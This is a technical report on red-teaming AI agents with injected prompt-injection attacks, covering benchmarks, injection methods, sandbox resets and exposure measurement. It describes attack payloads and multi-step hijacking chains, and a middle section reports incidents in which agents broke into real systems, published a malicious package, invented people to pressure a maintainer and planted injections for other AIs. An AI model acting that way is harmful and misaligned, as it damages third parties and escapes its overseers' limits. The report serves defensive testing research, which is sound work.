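# Injecting red-team attacks into running AI agents to measure safety and robustness

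## Agents, sandboxes and injected attacks

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools or by tapping and typing on a screen. People connect agents to email accounts, code repositories, shops and phones. Much of what an agent reads there comes from strangers, and a language model has no dependable way to tell its user's instructions from those that someone else has put in a web page or message. Red-teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find out how it fails. To red-team an agent, testers give it an ordinary task and place hostile content where it will read it. They then check whether the agent did something harmful and whether it still finished the task.

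Attacks of this sort also work outside the laboratory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without any click from the user.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox and calendar to answer an email from Maria, who wants to meet next week. The assistant finds and reads Maria's message, checks the calendar for a free hour, sends a reply, and tells the user it has replied. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe this as a cycle in which the model infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result, and uses that result to choose the following step. The software that runs this cycle, called the harness, supplies the prompt, the tools, the memory and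 the stopping rule. Zhu and Cai cite coding agents whose performance changed when researchers redesigned the interface without changing the model. A test result therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and "target agent" here means the two together.

One complete run of the target agent on one task is an episode, or rollout. The recorded sequence of its actions and observations is the trajectory. In notation adapted from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is the observation that comes back. The episode with Maria's email is then

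τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃, a₄)

where a₁ is the inbox search and o₁ Maria's message, a₂ the calendar lookup and o₂ the week's appointments, a₃ the sending of the reply and o₃ the mail program's confirmation. The closing message to the user, a₄, calls no tool and so ends the episode. Before each action the model has in view its standing instructions, the user's request, and everything earlier in the sequence.

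An injection alters an observation. Suppose an outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation whose description field tells any AI that reads it to forward private mail to an outside address. The hostile text is the payload, δ. The description field is the surface, meaning a part of the environment that can carry a payload. The lookup at step 2 now returns the real appointments with the payload among them. For an alteration at step k in general,

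õₖ = oₖ ⊕ δ

τ′ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, õₖ, a′ₖ₊₁, o′ₖ₊₁, …)

The sign ⊕ means that the payload is placed inside the genuine content. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for phone screens. The attacker directly changes only the observation õₖ. The primed terms can differ from the clean run only because the agent may act differently after reading the payload. The altered observation stays in the model's context for the rest of the episode, so a payload the agent reads at step 2 can still take effect several steps later.

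Testers run these attacks in a sandbox, an isolated copy or simulation of the working environment where actions have no outside effect. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a sandbox that stores an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive as data objects filled with invented content. The agent's tools read and write those objects, so "sending" an email changes only a simulated mailbox. After the episode, small programs called verifiers inspect the final state, one to check whether the user's goal was met and another to check whether the attacker's was. Testers need both results because, as He and colleagues note, an agent that halts before the unauthorized action defeats the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished.

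### Hostile users and hostile third parties

In a direct attack the user is the adversary. Some users simply make harmful requests. AgentHarm, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, consists of openly malicious multi-step tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment, and scores agents on whether they refuse the tasks or carry them out. Other users try to override the developer's rules. OpenAI's report *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls these attempts direct prompt injections. In either case the agent should decline the request.

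In an indirect prompt injection, the user means well, but a third party has hidden instructions in something the agent will read. He and colleagues assume an attacker who can replace selected observations with contaminated ones but cannot change the standing instructions, the user's request, the agent's past actions or the model's weights. They also assume that the attacker knows which defence the agent uses, a cautious assumption common in security work.

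The assistant needs the appointments in o₂ to answer Maria, and the payload sits among them, so instead of refusing the whole observation it has to disregard the payload and use the rest. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) add in *AgentDyn* that most instructions from third parties are honest and some are necessary. For example, when a bank emails a one-time code and asks the customer to verify a large payment with it, the agent has to comply to finish the payment. An agent that ignored every instruction in its observations would resist injection very well but fail at many ordinary tasks.

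Some test suites include both hostile requests and indirect injections. The DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark, which *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses, covers both across fourteen categories of risk. Research on attacking running agents mostly studies indirect injection, because injected content reaches the agent in the middle of its work, while a hostile request usually arrives before the agent has done anything.

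### Four degrees of dynamic injection

Researchers call many of these tests "dynamic" but mean different things by it. One way to distinguish them is by what can still change after the tester has written a payload, and when it can change.

In the simplest arrangement, the red team plants the payload, such as a calendar invitation, in a live environment before the agent starts. The payload's wording and location are fixed, but the environment changes in response to the agent's actions. For example, a message the agent deletes is gone at the next step, and a meeting it books appears in the calendar.

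A tester can instead trigger the payload when the agent reaches the relevant page. Jin and colleagues do this on simulated Android phones, using a background program that watches the screen, shows the hostile content when the agent opens a matching page, and hides it when the agent leaves. In the running example, the poisoned description would appear only when the assistant opened next week's calendar. To the agent, this looks the same as a planted payload, but the tester controls when the agent encounters it and has a record of whether the encounter happened.

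Between episodes, the attacker can revise the payload itself. After watching an attempt fail, it rewrites the hostile text, resets the sandbox and tries again. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), the attacker is also an AI agent, and it must write an analysis of why the last injection failed before it submits a new one. Each retry requires another run of the target agent, and He and colleagues note that strong search methods can need hundreds of runs per task. The number of runs that testers allow is called the attack budget. Machine-learning papers often call an attacker "adaptive" if it knows the defence, while security researchers use the word for one that refines its attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. He and colleagues treat these as separate properties, calling the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

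Finally, an attacker might revise its attack within an episode. If the assistant ignored the calendar entry, the attacker could adapt the next incoming email. Wallace and colleagues come close to this with GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained. Their software can interrupt a run at a tool call, for instance when the target agent reads an email body or a calendar description. GPT-Red typically receives the user's latest message and the original content, tests drafts against the target model, and submits a final version, which the software inserts before resuming the run.

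The payload in this design can depend on what has already happened in the episode, but the attacker can make only one edit, to a single tool response or a limited set of files. The system discards the trial runs. In the notation above, there is only one õₖ, whereas full revision within an episode would require a second alteration chosen after seeing a′ₖ₊₁. GPT-Red can do this in some conversational settings, where it interacts with the target over several turns and can adjust its attack as it goes. Wallace and colleagues' indirect attacks on tool-using agents can fairly be described as one pause and one edit.

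A test can combine these degrees, as when Jin and colleagues trigger the payload on arrival and also revise it between runs. A more elaborate test does not imply a more sophisticated real-world attacker. Their testers use the agent's recorded trajectory to write the payload and choose where to put it, but the finished payload is a fixed piece of text or a fake dialog box that an ordinary outsider could put there.

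### From InjecAgent to AgentDyn

Early benchmarks fixed their injection points in advance. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Zhan and colleagues give the agent the poisoned tool response directly, as if it had already called the right tool, and check what it does next. For attacks that steal data, they also check the step after that, using GPT-4 to simulate the output of the tool that retrieves the data. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase reinforced it.

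AgentDojo, later the same year, let the agent choose its own steps. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks across four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and crossed them with the attacker goals for each setting, which gave 629 cases. The data in each setting contains placeholders at preset locations, such as the body of an email, where an attack can go. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want the benchmark to become a static list of attacks, so anyone can supply a new attack function that fills the placeholders. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations in AgentDojo, so the benchmark seems to have grown, and success rates from different years may be calculated over different numbers of cases.

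Li and colleagues objected that AgentDojo's tasks are too predictable. By their count, only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 560 attack cases and 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. All 60 tasks require replanning. The environment also reacts in real time. For example, after the agent fills in a web form, an email with an invoice arrives in the inbox.

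| | InjecAgent (2024) | AgentDojo (2024) | AgentDyn (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 1,054 | 629 | 560 |
| Tools available per task, average | 2 | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Steps per task, average | 1 | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Applications per task, average | 1 | 1.38 | 3.17 |
| Place of the payload | preset field in one ready-made tool response | preset placeholders in the environment's data | preset fields that an outsider could plausibly write to, such as a web page's advertisement banner |

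Some defences performed very differently on the new tasks. CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, had reached near-zero attack success on AgentDojo while keeping utility high. AgentDojo's tasks were predictable enough that an agent could complete them while keeping to its first plan. On AgentDyn, CaMeL let no attack through, but it completed none of the users' tasks with any of the models tested.

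*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) runs AgentDyn's 560 attacked episodes alongside clean ones. As a control, it also gives the agent each attacker goal as a direct, legitimate request. If an agent cannot complete the task when its user asks, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence of resistance.

### What a fixed attack can miss

In InjecAgent, every agent sees every payload because the tester supplies the poisoned response. Its successors gave up this advantage by letting agents choose their own actions, so an agent may never encounter the payload. Suppose the mailbox assistant can find a free hour either by listing the week's appointments with their descriptions or by calling a function that returns only the open slots. If it requests only the open slots, it never reads the poisoned invitation. The verifier then finds a finished task and no leaked mail, the same result as for an assistant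 that read the payload and ignored it.

Jin and colleagues make this their main complaint against existing phone benchmarks, which record such an agent as safe although nothing has tested it. The arithmetic is simple. An agent cannot obey a payload that it has not read, so, leaving coincidence aside,

attack success rate = exposure rate × conditional attack success rate

where the exposure rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reads the payload, and the conditional rate counts successes among those episodes only. Imagine one agent that meets the payload in 90% of episodes and obeys it in 20% of those, and another that meets it in 30% and obeys it in half. The headline rates are 18% and 15%. The second agent looks slightly safer, and it is two and a half times as likely to obey an attack that reaches it.

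AgentDojo partly solves this problem. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that a correct solution needs, and the software puts payloads only in the output of those tools. This works well when a task takes three or four steps and has one sensible solution. It gives less assurance for the phone tasks that Jin and colleagues start from, which average 27.8 steps across several apps. This report later gives the measured rates at which agents miss planted payloads.

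Attacks with fixed wording can understate how vulnerable an agent is. On AgentDyn, with the same widely known attack template, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 37.8% of cases and the newer GPT-5-mini in 0.4%. Li and colleagues think newer models have probably been trained on such templates. If so, the low figure may show little more than resistance to one familiar phrasing. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes how to turn fixed-template benchmarks into adaptive attacks, cites an earlier study of twelve defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. Adaptive attackers got through most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) reports that existing attacks on screen-operating agents do very poorly when the surrounding web pages vary, so they reveal little about how vulnerable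 the agents are.

Fixed attacks are cheap (running all 629 AgentDojo cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024), anyone can repeat them, and every agent faces the same text in the same place. If a tester instead places attacks along the path each agent takes, the agents' exposure is more equal, but they may face different payloads at different points. A comparison between two agents is then fair only to the extent that the attacker is equally skilled against both.

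## Getting an attack into a running sandbox

A tester can store the payload in the sandbox's data, insert it into a tool's reply before it reaches the agent, or draw it on the screen when the agent opens the right page. The tester can also do without a working sandbox and have a language model write the tools' replies, including the payload. These methods differ in how closely they match what an outsider could do and in whether a tester can repeat the test under the same conditions.

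### Writing the payload into the environment

The simplest way to insert an attack is with ordinary tools. In the running example, the tester sends the poisoned calendar invitation as an outsider would, choosing the wording and which field to put it in. The agent sees a normal record. Because the tools share one set of stored data, any tool that shows the description will show the same text.

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, spell out what such a field needs. They define an attack point as

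p = ⟨a, W, R⟩

where a is a field that holds free text, W is the set of tools that can change it, and R is the set of tools that return its contents. Both sets need at least one member, or the payload cannot get in or cannot get out. Their software looks for attack points automatically. It discards fields such as ID numbers and timestamps, then has a language model examine the tools' source code to work out which tools write and read each remaining field. Next it records the agent doing its task without any attack, and keeps only the fields that the agent's own tool calls would have returned. Finally, an attacking agent reads the chosen field and adds the payload to the end of what is already there, so the content that the user's task depends on survives.

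Mou and colleagues filtered out 103 of the 191 simulated environments that had passed their quality checks, because those 103 had either nowhere to write a payload or no occasion for the agent to read it. The remaining 88 contained an attack point that an agent would come across in its work.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) gives each simulated service a separate set of injection tools that the target agent cannot see. Each tool corresponds to one entry point, such as an incoming Gmail message, a Zoom invitation or a product review on eBay, and the tester passes it the payload as a parameter. This makes it easy to attack through several services in one episode. In one example, an email adds an item to the user's to-do list about updating an emergency contact, a Slack message adds another about sending that contact a deposit, and a calendar note asks the agent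 to work through the list. Each item looks harmless, but an agent that completes the list makes the attacker the emergency contact and then sends the attacker the deposit.

This method makes it easy to give the attacker too much access. Mou and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same tools as the target agent, so a field can count as an entry point because the account's owner can edit it, even if a stranger couldn't. Chen and colleagues' entry points and AgentDyn's outsider-writable fields avoid most of this problem, but someone has to decide what strangers can write to in each service.

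### Intercepting a tool's output

To write an attack into an environment, the tester has to own that environment. With AgentDojo, that means rebuilding the agent's surroundings inside the benchmark. Red Hat, the open-source software company, objects that developers then test a copy of their agent instead of the one they are about to deploy. Its own framework, MiDojo, announced in August 2026, leaves the agent where it is and replaces its tools with fakes.

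When the mailbox assistant asks for next week's appointments, the request goes to a fake calendar tool. The fake tool can get the real appointments from the real calendar, add the payload to one of the descriptions and return the result. It can also return staged data without contacting the real calendar, or just record the request. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and MiDojo supplies a stand-in server for these agents. Other agents load the fake tools as a software extension. The tester does not modify the agent in either case. In *MiDojo*, Pandraju, Maniloff and colleagues call this arrangement "swiss-cheese" because the tester decides, tool by tool, which requests reach the real world.

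The tester controls the whole reply here, which most attackers could not do. Pandraju and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: a malicious prompt, a compromised data source and a hijacked tool response. An attacker needs only the second to plant a hostile invitation. To remove Maria's real appointments from the reply, an attacker would have to run the calendar service or have broken into it. The software makes both edits equally easy, so the tester has to decide which attacker the test represents and make only the changes that attacker could make.

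A payload added by interception also exists only in the reply that carried it. If the agent then opens the same invitation with a tool that the tester forgot to cover, the hostile text is missing. The agent then has two conflicting versions of one record, which would not happen with a real invitation and could reveal the test.

Forwarding carries a more serious risk. If the assistant obeys the payload and calls the email tool, recording the request is enough to show that the attack works, but forwarding it actually sends the private mail. MiDojo can also run against in-memory data or sealed containers instead of live services. It monitors what happens there, so it can catch harmful actions that the agent does not mention in its answer. If the agent never read the payload, MiDojo marks the result as not applicable rather than as a pass.

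### Triggering on arrival

Jin and colleagues test phone agents that work from screenshots and respond with taps, swipes and typing, so there is no tool reply to edit. Android also keeps apps separate, which rules out the hidden page elements used in web attacks. Their system, MobileProbe, therefore draws the payload on the screen.

It recognises the right page with a three-part template. Suppose the task involves a text conversation with a particular contact. The general part identifies any conversation page in the Messages app by the app's internal name and the labels common to all such pages. The specific part picks out the conversation with that contact, since otherwise the payload would appear in every conversation the agent opened. The display part gives the position, size and maximum length of the text.

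To build the templates, Jin and colleagues run an agent on ordinary tasks and save a screenshot and layout description of each page it visits. Features that stay the same across pages of one type go into the general part, and features that vary go into the specific part. A person then marks where strangers' text could plausibly appear, such as product reviews in a shopping app or message bodies in a chat app.

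When the current page matches the template, MobileProbe's background program covers the genuine text with the payload, using a font and colours that a vision model has identified from a screenshot. Alternatively, it shows a fake dialog box in the middle of the screen, once per visit, imitating a prompt from a tampered copy of an app. The program logs that the payload appeared and hides it when the agent leaves the page.

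The program needs full control of the simulated phone, which the imagined attacker does not have. Jin and colleagues rejected floating windows over other apps as an attack because Android requires a special permission for them, and rejected notifications because they disappear quickly and hold little text. Their own program also draws over other apps, but in its text attacks it does so only to imitate a message or post that an attacker could send.

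The imitation never puts the hostile text in the app's stored data, so if the agent forwarded the message with the app's own button, the recipient would get the clean version. The log records only that the payload was on the screen. Jin and colleagues treat this as exposure, which is reasonable as long as the agent takes a screenshot before moving on. The same agent can also take a different route when it repeats a task, so it occasionally misses the chosen page.

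### Simulating the environment with a language model

All of these methods need working software behind the tools, so a tester who wants to try an agent on hotel bookings or hospital records must first find or build a booking or records system. A quicker way is to give a language model the agent's request and a description of the tool, and have it send the agent a reply that looks like any other tool output. The tester controls the description and can tell the model to include the payload. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4 this way for one step of InjecAgent's data-theft cases.

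Using a simulator makes it easy to extend testing to new domains, but Mou and colleagues object that its replies vary from run to run. When the agent requests the same week's appointments, the simulator might show Tuesday as free in one run and booked in the next. If an attacker rewrites a payload between those runs and the new version succeeds, the tester cannot tell whether the wording or the calendar made the difference. The simulator may also contradict itself within a run, for example by omitting at step 6 a meeting that the agent booked at step 3. Unless the tester adds a stored record of events, a verifier has no final state to inspect.

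But building everything by hand is expensive. Chen and colleagues estimate that 17 specialists spent about 16,000 hours over 20 months on their platform and its test cases. They also spent $120,000 on model usage.

Mou and colleagues compromise by having a language model write the environment once, as a program. The model starts from example requests in two existing collections of tool-use tasks. It infers what kind of system the requests require, what that system stores, what rules it follows and what operations it offers, then turns this plan into code. One agent tries out the tools while another checks each result against the rules, and the software discards environments in which too few results pass. The resulting benchmark has 28 environments and 512 tools in total.

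The model now introduces variability only at the writing stage, because ordinary code produces the replies afterwards. That code can still be consistently wrong. For example, a synthetic bank might apply the same incorrect transfer rule every time, and an automated check against the model's own rules would not detect it. The range of environments also depends on the example requests, although testers can add new ones without programming by hand.

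### Snapshots, resets and parallel runs

An attacked episode leaves changes in the sandbox that can affect later runs. If the agent forwarded private mail on the first attempt, the message is still in the sent folder on the second, where the agent might find it and a verifier might count it as a new success. Testers therefore save a snapshot of the sandbox, a complete copy of its state, and reset to it before each run. Clean and attacked runs also need the same starting state, because otherwise the payload may not be what caused a difference between them.

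Resetting is one of the main design features of Chen and colleagues' DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, which can return any of its simulated services to a chosen snapshot. The platform simulates more than 50 services in 14 domains, including travel, finance, medicine and software development. The services have their own databases and copy the screens and tool definitions of real products such as Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. For each test case, the platform stores the user's request, the agent's settings, the exact sequence of injections, scripts that fill the mailboxes and calendars, and a program that judges the outcome.

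The platform also makes transitions repeatable. If sₜ is the state of the sandbox at step t and aₜ the agent's action, the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

with no element of chance in f. Replaying a recorded list of actions from the same snapshot then reproduces the episode exactly, so testers can go back to a successful attack and study it. They can also give several agents the same sequence of injections, knowing that the services will respond to each agent by the same rules.

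An agent can behave differently from run to run even when the services it uses are repeatable, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Testers therefore still have to run each case several times and average the results, as Jin and colleagues do with three runs per task. Their agents sometimes took different routes on identical tasks, which they attribute partly to phone screens that did not always display in the same way. With MiDojo, the tester can reset a container but not a live calendar, so any request that reaches a real service returns whatever is there that day.

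Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 6,682 tasks, so running each one once on eight agent configurations takes more than 53,000 episodes. At five minutes each, one after another, they would take about six months. Searching for attacks adds more runs. MobileProbe allows up to 15 live trials on each of 83 test cases, or up to 1,245 for a single agent. To run episodes in parallel, Chen and colleagues put every service in a container, a sealed unit of software that a machine can run in many copies at once. They keep each copy's data separate because, if two runs shared a mailbox, one agent could read the payload meant for another.

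### Keeping the sandbox closed

Resetting a sandbox undoes only what happened inside it. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed evaluations in which AI agents had reached real systems. These evaluations tested the models' own hacking ability, without injected attacks. But injection tests use similar sandboxes and deliberately provoke harmful actions, so the same set-up faults could let those actions affect real systems.

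#### A connection nobody knew about

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the "flag". The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

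In four of the six runs, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the fictional environment to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

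Models from other companies reached the internet through the same fault. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional target's name matched a real domain. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a Meta spokesperson called the cause a misconfiguration. According to Cyber Daily, Irregular said that the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

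Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That fairly describes how the models got onto the internet, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, since in all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

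#### A connection left open on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also planted hidden instructions where they expected other people's AI coding tools to read them, which is indirect prompt injection by the agent under test.

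OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. The prompt did not specify how they could use the internet. AISI names this omission as one possible cause, along with a mistake in some prompts that led agents to think the exercise had no legitimate solution. Neither fully explains the behavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the agents had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

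#### A permitted connection that agents broke through

The July incident at OpenAI began in a sandbox that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI initially said the sandbox's only permitted network connection was to an internal service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

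Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. The agents were meant to work separately, but they had turned the package service into a message board. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it unknowingly cleared the board, and agents soon made another. AISI saw something similar on a smaller scale when one agent left public messages and account details on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and agents in later runs found and used them.

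This is a problem for measuring success rates even when no outsider is harmed, because a rate calculated over 122 runs assumes that one run does not help another. Resetting each sandbox would not have removed the messages on GitHub, so testers have to check every service their sandboxes share as well as the sandboxes themselves.

#### What the testers changed

Anthropic's first lesson is to check every route to the internet before an evaluation begins. It also thinks its models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI's experience suggests that a list of targets alone is not enough, and AISI concludes that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect the limits. It now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI is building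 its networks so that breaking into one supporting service no longer opens a way to the internet or to other internal systems, and it is using its own models to attack these barriers continuously. A simple remedy for the name collisions is to give fictional companies domains that nobody else can own.

All three organisations also found out late. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but it discovered its incidents in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. AISI's agents were active from July 25 until July 28, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and the internet, but the people handling the package service's failure in July did not know what those observations meant.

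OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

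Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran newer models in it. It found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates it calls concerning. In each harmful case, the model had first stated that its environment was simulated. This time that was true, so the result gives little indication of what the same models would do if a sandbox were open by mistake.

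## Making sure the agent meets the attack

An agent may finish its task without ever reading the payload, so testers can't interpret a low attack success rate without knowing how often this happened. They can also make it less common by putting payloads where the agent is likely to look.

### Two ways for an attack to fail

The attack success rate equals the exposure rate times the conditional rate, provided that the attacker's goal is met only when the agent reads the payload. That is a safe assumption if the goal is to send private mail to a particular stranger's address, because an agent is unlikely to do that by chance.

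This shortcut doesn't work for some goals. In 28 of Jin and colleagues' 83 phone cases, the attacker wants to stop the agent from finishing its user's task. When the attack is planted text, the verifier checks whether the task failed. But the weakest of their three agents failed 73.5% of its tasks with no attack, so an attack could be counted as successful even if it had no effect. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, avoids this problem by discarding any attack whose success condition already holds in a run without the attack.

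Suppose two phone agents each obey half of the payloads they read, but the first misses 12.0% of the planted payloads and the second misses 22.9%. Their attack success rates are 0.880 × 0.5 = 44% and 0.771 × 0.5 = 39%. The second agent looks about five points safer only because it reaches the right page less often. Even if it obeyed every payload it read, its attack success rate could not exceed 77.1%.

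### How often phone agents miss a planted attack

The obedience in that example is invented, but Jin and colleagues measured the miss rates on three agents: Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro paired with a smaller model that locates buttons on the screen, and GUI-Owl, a small open model meant to run on the phone. They chose the page for each attack in three ways. In the first, a person with a background in security research did the task by hand and picked a page. In the second, they used the page that their software had picked for an agent built on a different model. In the third, the software picked a page from a clean run of the agent under test. A background program logged whether the payload appeared.

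| Basis for choosing the page | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with helper model | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert's judgement | 13.3% missed | 12.0% missed | 22.9% missed |
| Another agent's clean run | 12.0% missed | 10.8% missed | 15.7% missed |
| The agent's own clean run | 4.8% missed | 3.6% missed | 6.0% missed |

With 83 cases, each case counts for 1.2 points, so for the two Gemini agents the expert's page did only one case worse than a borrowed one. Jin and colleagues conclude that the problem is choosing a fixed page without regard to the agent's own route, whoever chooses it. Using each agent's own run also narrowed the gap between the best and worst agents from 10.8 points to 2.4, which matters more for comparing them than the lower average does.

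GUI-Owl missed the most attacks in every row. Jin and colleagues attribute this to weak navigation. Without an attack, GUI-Owl completes 26.5% of its tasks, compared with 54.6% and 56.6% for the other two agents. A fixed test therefore makes the least capable agent look safer than it is.

These miss rates probably understate how often agents miss planted text in general. Before the experiment, Jin and colleagues dropped text attacks on tasks whose clean run never reached a page that an outsider could write to, such as a task that opens the mail app but no individual email. Also, 39 of the 83 cases use fake dialog boxes, which are harder to miss because they can appear on any main screen of an app.

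### Why some misses remain

Choosing a page from the agent's own run still leaves misses because the same agent can take a different route next time.

Until the agent reads the payload, nothing in its context differs from a clean run, so the chance of exposure is the chance that a fresh clean run would visit the same page. A single recorded run is a poor estimate of that chance, because a page the agent visits in only half its runs still has a 50% chance of appearing in the recording. Jin and colleagues suggest recording several clean runs. If the agent visits a page in a share q of its runs, the page appears in all n recordings with probability qⁿ. With three recordings, a page visited in half of runs has a 12.5% chance of appearing in all three, and a page visited in 95% of runs has an 86% chance.

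In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to coding agents, keeping only files that the agent opened in all three clean runs. They also begin each coding task with a request to look around the project and skim its documentation. That should raise exposure, but it makes the task a little less like ordinary use. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs.

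Clean runs are a much weaker guide to what the agent will read in a large workspace. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on finance, consulting and legal tasks in workspaces of 115 to 328 files. In one comparison over 20 cases, the attacker had the user's full request and the record of one earlier run, and hid the payload in a file the agent had opened in that run. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash each read the payload in only 20% of episodes when it was at the top of the file. When it was near a passage that matched the task's keywords, they read it in 45% and 60% of episodes, respectively.

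This is probably partly because agents search long documents instead of reading them through. The Word and PDF files in these workspaces average 43 pages. The tester therefore has to know which passages the agent saw, not just that it opened the file.

Yang and colleagues got far higher exposure rates, 85% and 95%, by adding new files whose names contained a few keywords from the task. The chance that the agent opens such a file can differ from its chance of opening any file in a clean run, because it sees the attractive file name in a directory listing first.

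### How ToolHazard finds usable injection points

For agents that work through tools instead of screens, Mou and colleagues' ToolHazard automatically chooses where to place the attack. It keeps only free-text fields that the agent read in a run without an attack, and that at least one tool can write and at least one can return.

A field counts as free text only if both its data type and its meaning allow arbitrary text. An appointment's status is text, but if the only permitted values are "confirmed" and "cancelled", it can't hold a payload.

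A tool counts as a reader of a field only if its reply includes that field. A calendar function that checks every appointment internally but returns only the free hours is therefore not a reader of the appointments' descriptions.

The comparison with the clean run covers individual records, such as the description of one invitation. ToolHazard keeps a record that the agent read only if the environment's rules still allow someone to edit it and adding text leaves intact whatever the user's task needs. It then ranks the remaining records by how early the agent read them, earliest first. Early records are also more likely to be read, since an agent may finish before it reaches a late one. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), when payloads were placed at the second tool call or later, GPT-4o-mini never reached the payload in most of the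 failed attacks.

Mou and colleagues generated 1,800 candidate attacks for training data and kept 1,040, after removing faulty ones and ones that the agent did not encounter on a clean run. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), which studies whether planted warnings make agents refuse legitimate work, describes a similar check on 63 pairs of test cases. In 12 of the pairs, the tools never displayed the field that held the planted text, so no agent could have read it and every agent would have appeared to resist.

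The agent may still not read the payload in the attacked run, because the first three filters show only that a payload can reach an agent, and the clean run shows only that one agent read that record once. Testers who build a set of attacks from one agent's clean runs and reuse it on other agents should also expect misses like those that Jin and colleagues found with borrowed pages.

### Checking that the agent read the payload

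Testers cannot reliably tell from an agent's behavior whether it saw the attack, because agents often ignore a payload silently. Guo and colleagues found that, among attacks that reached the agent and failed, GPT-4o ignored the payload without comment in 81.3% of cases and explicitly refused in 0.7%. For the more resistant GPT-5.4, the figures were 66.8% and 33.2%. Explicit refusals are more common in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), at 68.4% of 14,560 runs. But in another 21.6% of runs, the hostile content reached the model and the agent neither refused nor complied enough to count as partly obeying.

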